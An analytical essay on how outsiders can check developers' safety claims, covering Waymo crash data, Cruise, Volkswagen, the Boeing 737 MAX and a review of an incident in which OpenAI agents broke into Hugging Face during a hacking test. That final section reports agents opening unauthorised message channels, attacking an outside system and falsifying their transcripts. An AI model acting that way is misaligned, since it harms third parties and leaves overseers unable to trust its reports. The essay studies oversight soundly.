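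Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

This result depends on how the researchers judged minor crashes. They set aside 308 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and would have had to misjudge 139 of those for the total to reach the 203 that would have matched the human rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model classify the same kind of reports under written rules, and judged 26.8% of crashes reportable where the IIHS researchers judged 21.6%. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would still be about 61%. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a fleet no safer than human drivers. Outsiders can therefore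 be fairly confident, even without seeing Waymo's vehicle logs, that its cars crashed less often than human drivers.

Outsiders can be much less confident about how large the difference is in any one city. The table compares injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo's count, Waymo cars | Waymo's count, human drivers | Reduction | IIHS count, Waymo cars | IIHS count, human drivers | Reduction |
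|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |
| All cities studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The overall reductions agree almost exactly, but the underlying rates differ. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, while the IIHS figures stop at the end of 2024. Waymo also counts every reported injury, while the IIHS researchers usually left out cases such as someone complaining of pain and then leaving the scene. The rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times as high in Waymo's figures. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo used the city and gave more weight to the places where it drives most.

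San Francisco's own framework adds another human average, 75 injuries per 100 million miles. On the same scale, the IIHS's human average is 149 and Waymo's is 377. Much of the difference is legitimate, because the framework counts injured people on all the country's roads, while the other two count vehicles in injury crashes on city streets. But a regulator who compared Waymo's reported rate of 67 with the threshold of 75 would conclude that its cars were barely safer than human drivers. If those crashes injured an average of 1.2 people, Waymo's rate of injured people would exceed the threshold. A regulator that publishes a threshold should therefore publish how it calculated the human average and calculate the company's rate in the same way.

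San Francisco also illustrates a problem with police records. When the IIHS researchers included crashes without injuries, Waymo's reduction there was only 35%, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain it. The published data support this, since injury crashes made up 53% of the human crashes in police records around San Francisco but 44% in Los Angeles, under the same state reporting threshold. If police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

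### What remains in dispute

Critics have asked whether empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the IIHS counted had nobody on board, so fewer people could get hurt. In Jang's analysis of the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving only the human comparison group. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

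Waymo replies that empty cars do not distort its airbag figures, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit. But to judge how safe passengers are, a city would need separate mileage figures for occupied and empty trips, which Waymo does not publish.

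Outside evidence is too limited to confirm Waymo's claim that its driverless cars injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do. The IIHS found three crashes between Waymo's driverless cars and cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty ranges from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo, using over five times the mileage, counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers. Someone could now repeat the IIHS analysis with the newer reports.

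Insurance claims provide a different kind of check because people outside the company usually file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The claims came from outside Waymo, but the company helped analyze them. The 2026 paper also uses Waymo's published mileage to work out what liability insurance should cost, which would be difficult for a company that kept its mileage secret.

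Yoshida and Koopman object to the emphasis on crashes. They cite reports of robotaxis driving into flood water, passing stopped school buses and travelling on light-rail tracks, and argue that people expect careful and competent driving as well as few collisions. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing does not appear in Waymo's crash table. The lower crash rates are evidence of safety, but a gate based only on them would miss this behaviour until someone was hurt.

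### Crashes without miles

The IIHS researchers also counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox in the federal data, but they could not calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage. If Zoox had driven 2 million miles, its rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, higher than human drivers' rate, but if it had driven 10 million, its rate would be 1 per million, lower than Waymo's.

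California's mileage reports on test driving have filled part of this gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco for human ride-hail drivers, supervised test cars, and Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars.

Jang compared types of crash to try to learn something about every company without using mileage. Crashes in which a car turned across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison can show where driverless cars differ from human drivers, but not whether they are safer. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because it had many collisions with other cars.

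Jang also found that companies label driverless cars differently in the federal table. Waymo marks its cars as having no operator, while Cruise marked its own as having a remote one. A researcher who selects only cars with no operator gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and may mistake them for data on the whole industry.

Towing data pose a similar problem. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those reversing crashes remained.

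Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA keep one main record per crash, require companies to report their miles by location every month, and bar them from redacting entire crash narratives. Nearly all the narratives the researchers read were at least partly redacted.

They also warn that reading every narrative by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. The delay is already serious. The IIHS published its findings in July 2026 using data that ended in December 2024, and Waymo drove about 220 million of its 271 million miles after the data ended. A regulator that waited for this kind of study before each gate would be judging the fleet as it was about a year and a half earlier.

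### What the companies' own accounts leave out

Outsiders often depend on a company's written narrative of its own crash. Jang tested how complete these narratives are by comparing them with the boxes the company ticks on the same form. In 512 crashes, the form named a police agency, but at least 237 of the narratives did not mention the police. At least 20 of 112 narratives left out that an airbag had inflated. These omissions may not be deliberate, since the writer of a narrative may have seen no reason to repeat what was on the form. Still, a reader who relied on the narratives would think some of these crashes were less serious than they were.

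The wording of a company's narrative can also affect which vehicle seems to have struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but Jang's AI model agreed in only seven after reading the company's narrative. The model may have misread the narratives, but Jang attributes the disagreement to the company's framing. The same problem could affect the IIHS researchers' finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. They also used narratives to identify the striking car, and their finding is based on two crashes. Jang's own estimate uses the points of contact instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas human drivers struck and were struck equally often. The automated cars' advantage therefore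 seems real, although companies also report the points of contact.

To check further, someone would need the video and sensor records, which could show whether a car hit from behind had braked for no good reason. Jang found no sign of such a bias in the rear-end crashes, but could check only whether the car was stationary at impact, and cars waiting at a red light are stationary too.

Outsiders also cannot see whether a particular software release was dangerous. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 5 million miles, it would cause about three extra crashes and raise Waymo's overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Anyone can compare successive downloads to look for a bad month. But companies may withhold the software version from the federal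 reports, so only Waymo, or an auditor with its records, could match the crashes to the update.

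## Cases in which outside scrutiny tested the developer's account

Outsiders sometimes get to compare a company's internal records with what it told regulators and the public, usually because something has gone badly wrong. For each case below, we can ask whether published metrics or an audit would have exposed the problem sooner.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In 2023 California's regulators allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The state had no further approval stage. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was pinned underneath, about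 20 feet.

Cruise's records showed the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 the next morning. The car's 45-second video was ready at 2:14, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished processing. An engineer had already worked out what happened and posted it in the company's emergency chat at 3:45.

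These details come from a review that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed with the CPUC. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. But according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some of the staff who gave the briefings learned of it only as they watched the video with regulators.

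Cruise planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself". At three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging to the regulators. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. Cruise's communications staff had also drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing this was wrong. The company did not correct the public story once it knew.

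The California DMV, which said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, even with access to Cruise's computers. NHTSA had received the full video within hours of its own briefing, but Cruise's first written reports to the agency left out the dragging.

The suspension did Cruise far more damage than the fines, which were small. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a penalty of up to $1.5 million over claims of a cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. After the suspension, Cruise never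 returned to driverless service in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel had better access than most auditors get, collecting more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had tried to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it could not interview four of the contractors who were at the scene. The law professor Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The prosecutors' case concerned a written report, so it does not directly contradict the firm's view of the meetings. But because the firm did not interview the regulators, its review is weak evidence about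 whether Cruise was honest with them.

Published injury rates would not have exposed the flaw in the software. This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles, a rate of about 20 per 100 million miles, well below San Francisco's threshold of 75 for all injuries. An auditor reading Cruise's safety case might have asked what the car did after hitting something it could not identify. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. It is harder to say whether an auditor would have thought of a person trapped under the car.

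The disclosure failure would have been easier to prevent. If the federal crash form had required companies to report whether the vehicle moved after the impact, Cruise would have had to disclose the movement or lie. A rule requiring companies to hand over a recording that runs until the car comes to rest would have prevented the dispute about what each official saw.

### Volkswagen's published test

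Volkswagen's regulators had plenty of data, but it came from a laboratory. To sell a model in the US, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year. It must show that the car's exhaust stays within set limits while the car runs on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesels had software that recognised the test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel and turned up the exhaust controls. On the road the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

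The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, found the problem by accident. It expected to show that diesels sold under strict American limits were clean in ordinary driving, and hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them on the road with portable equipment. The results, published in May 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, was generally within the limit.

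Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's air regulator tested them again in 2015 and found that they were still over the limit. Regulators had approved the cars every year since 2009, but they now refused to approve Volkswagen's diesels for the 2016 model year until the company explained the difference. That pressure led Volkswagen to admit in September 2015 what the software did.

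Volkswagen's software cheated on the official emissions test, an extreme case of Goodhart's law, and the remedy was to measure emissions in conditions the software did not detect as a test. More publication would not have helped, because the metric, the threshold and the test were already public. An audit that repeated the official test would not have helped either, because the cars passed it every time. The driving tests that NHTSA is preparing for automated vehicles will need similar checks on ordinary roads. Such checks can be cheap, since testing three cars was enough to expose Volkswagen.

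### The Boeing 737 MAX

To enter service, an airliner needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues once it accepts the design. The FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing's staff therefore approved many parts of the 737 MAX before the FAA certified it in March 2017.

The plane had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, depended on two kinds of sensor reading, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could now set it off repeatedly.

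Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Investigators, reporters and a congressional committee then worked out how the function had changed. The committee also found a record of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

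Before the first crash, the Boeing 737 MAX's published accident record was perfect, so it gave no warning of the danger. An auditor who compared the safety assessment with the finished aircraft would have had a good chance of noticing that the MCAS flight-control software could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at a time, not the 0.6 degrees stated in the assessment. The FAA's delegation of certification work made this less likely, because the people best placed to make the comparison worked for Boeing and were under pressure to keep the programme on schedule.

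After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. Publishing it earlier would have given airlines and pilots the chance to refuse to fly the plane, though nobody can know whether they would have done so.

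### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses also began with a change to software already in service. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the company's cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' movements, and a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

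Waymo alone decided whether to make that release, since no regulator had to approve it. The outside evidence came mainly from the Austin school district, whose bus cameras record vehicles passing illegally.

| Date | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Monitoring picks up what proves to be the first known event | |
| October | Engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events | NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th; the district writes to Waymo on the 29th, with 12 violations on camera |
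| 5 to 17 November | The company installs a fix in stages | |
| 20 November | | The district has counted 19 violations |
| 2 to 10 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall and Waymo files it | |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gives a car a wrong answer | A bus camera records the car passing |
| November 2026 | Waymo reports no citations since March | NHTSA asks whether the recall worked |

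Waymo used its log to detect the fault within days or weeks and trace it to a cause, which an outside audit between phases could not have done. But the public did not see the rate that Waymo's engineers were analysing. If Waymo had published it monthly, the increase would have been visible in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency instead opened its investigation because of media reports.

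The Austin school district (Austin ISD) complained that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road. Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November and did not finish until the 17th, so the five violations are poor evidence that the fix failed and better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

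Four days after the district's letter, the official in charge of NHTSA's defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. It refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

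The January incident shows what that judgement missed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waymo's fix had removed a different cause of illegal passing. A careful audit of the fix might have approved it, but the district's cameras count every illegal pass, whatever its cause.

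The fix probably did help. The district had documented 23 violations by late January, according to Education Week (2026), four of them in the previous roughly six weeks of school. At the earlier pace of 1.5 a week, it would have documented about nine in that time. If the pace had not changed, the chance of four or fewer would be only about 5%.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said its fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). At least 14 of the school district's violations came before the fix was complete. If NHTSA included those, it must know of at least 15 later ones, which is more than the district had reported by the end of January. The additional ones may come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own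 files, but outsiders cannot tell because NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is encouraging but incomplete, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known event in September 2025.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. The district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 such passes a year, according to School Transportation News, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. Waymo may well do better than the average driver, but checking this would require dividing each group's illegal passes by the number of stopped buses it met. Waymo's sensors can count the stopped buses its own cars meet, and the district has an independent count of violations. An auditor with access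 to both could calculate Waymo's rate, which neither Waymo nor the district can establish alone. Estimating how many stopped buses human drivers meet would take a separate survey.

### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

The NTSB has the legal power to obtain records and publishes its findings without needing the company's approval. No public body did the same job when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. Instead, OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, to examine the incident.

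METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days in total at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could run their own experiments. The records they first received included about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It chose these with a simpler search for agents that had exchanged messages through the main shared channel.

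The reviewers then tested whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who compares towing invoices with a robotaxi company's log does much the same.

From these records, the reviewers estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's early account as saying that the agents broke in to steal the test answers, but the reviewers thought the main aim was to find out how the scoring worked. Knowing which is right would help someone design a safer test.

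The reviewers could not settle everything a regulator would want to know. OpenAI set the dates under review, which left out a later breach of the company's systems. Its investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They therefore offer no view on whether the company's new controls are adequate, which matters most at the next decision on whether a system can advance.

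The agents' records were less trustworthy than a car's. Some agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained small falsified passages. The reviewers found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. Future reviewers could reduce this problem by using a model from a different developer, though it might share some of the same weaknesses.

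OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers gave OpenAI more than 100 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and it allowed them to publish 30. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

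METR's staff write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to weigh that risk.

An audit before July might have caught the warning signs. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that, since at least May, the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised ways of exchanging messages. An embedded evaluator could have heard this two months before the break-in and asked what would stop the agents doing it during a hacking test. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's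 investigation. If companies also published a monthly count, outsiders could see whether the behaviour was becoming more common, although the count would also rise if a company looked harder for incidents.

### Why the record is full of failures

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers' accounts are wrong, because people investigate after a crash, a break-in or a suspicious measurement, and a review that finds nothing wrong rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 companies describe the safety of their systems and five of the descriptions are false. If outside investigators expose four of the false ones and publish reviews of only two of the 95 true ones, two thirds of the published cases will involve a false description, although only 5% of all the descriptions are false.

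The bias can also run the other way, because undetected failures don't get written up. Volkswagen sold its diesels in the United States for about six years before its cheating on emissions tests became public, and the study that started the investigation was meant to show that such cars were clean.

That study also contains the clearest confirmation of a developer's account. The engineers tested the BMW X5 with the same kind of equipment and methods as the Volkswagens. It generally met the limit on the road, exceeding it mainly on hilly rural routes. One car is a small sample, but BMW had no control over the test, and the same method had just caught a car that cheated. This makes the result more convincing than a pass from an auditor with no record of finding failures.

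In a larger example, the insurance institute's study of Waymo's crashes broadly supported the company's claim about injuries. The researchers needed Waymo's published mileage to check the claim, so confirmations also come from a biased sample, which favours companies that publish enough to be checked.

Investigators can avoid both biases by choosing what to check at random, before anyone suspects a problem. The back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat were chosen this way, so they could measure how common false passes were. No equivalent figure exists for driverless cars or frontier AI.
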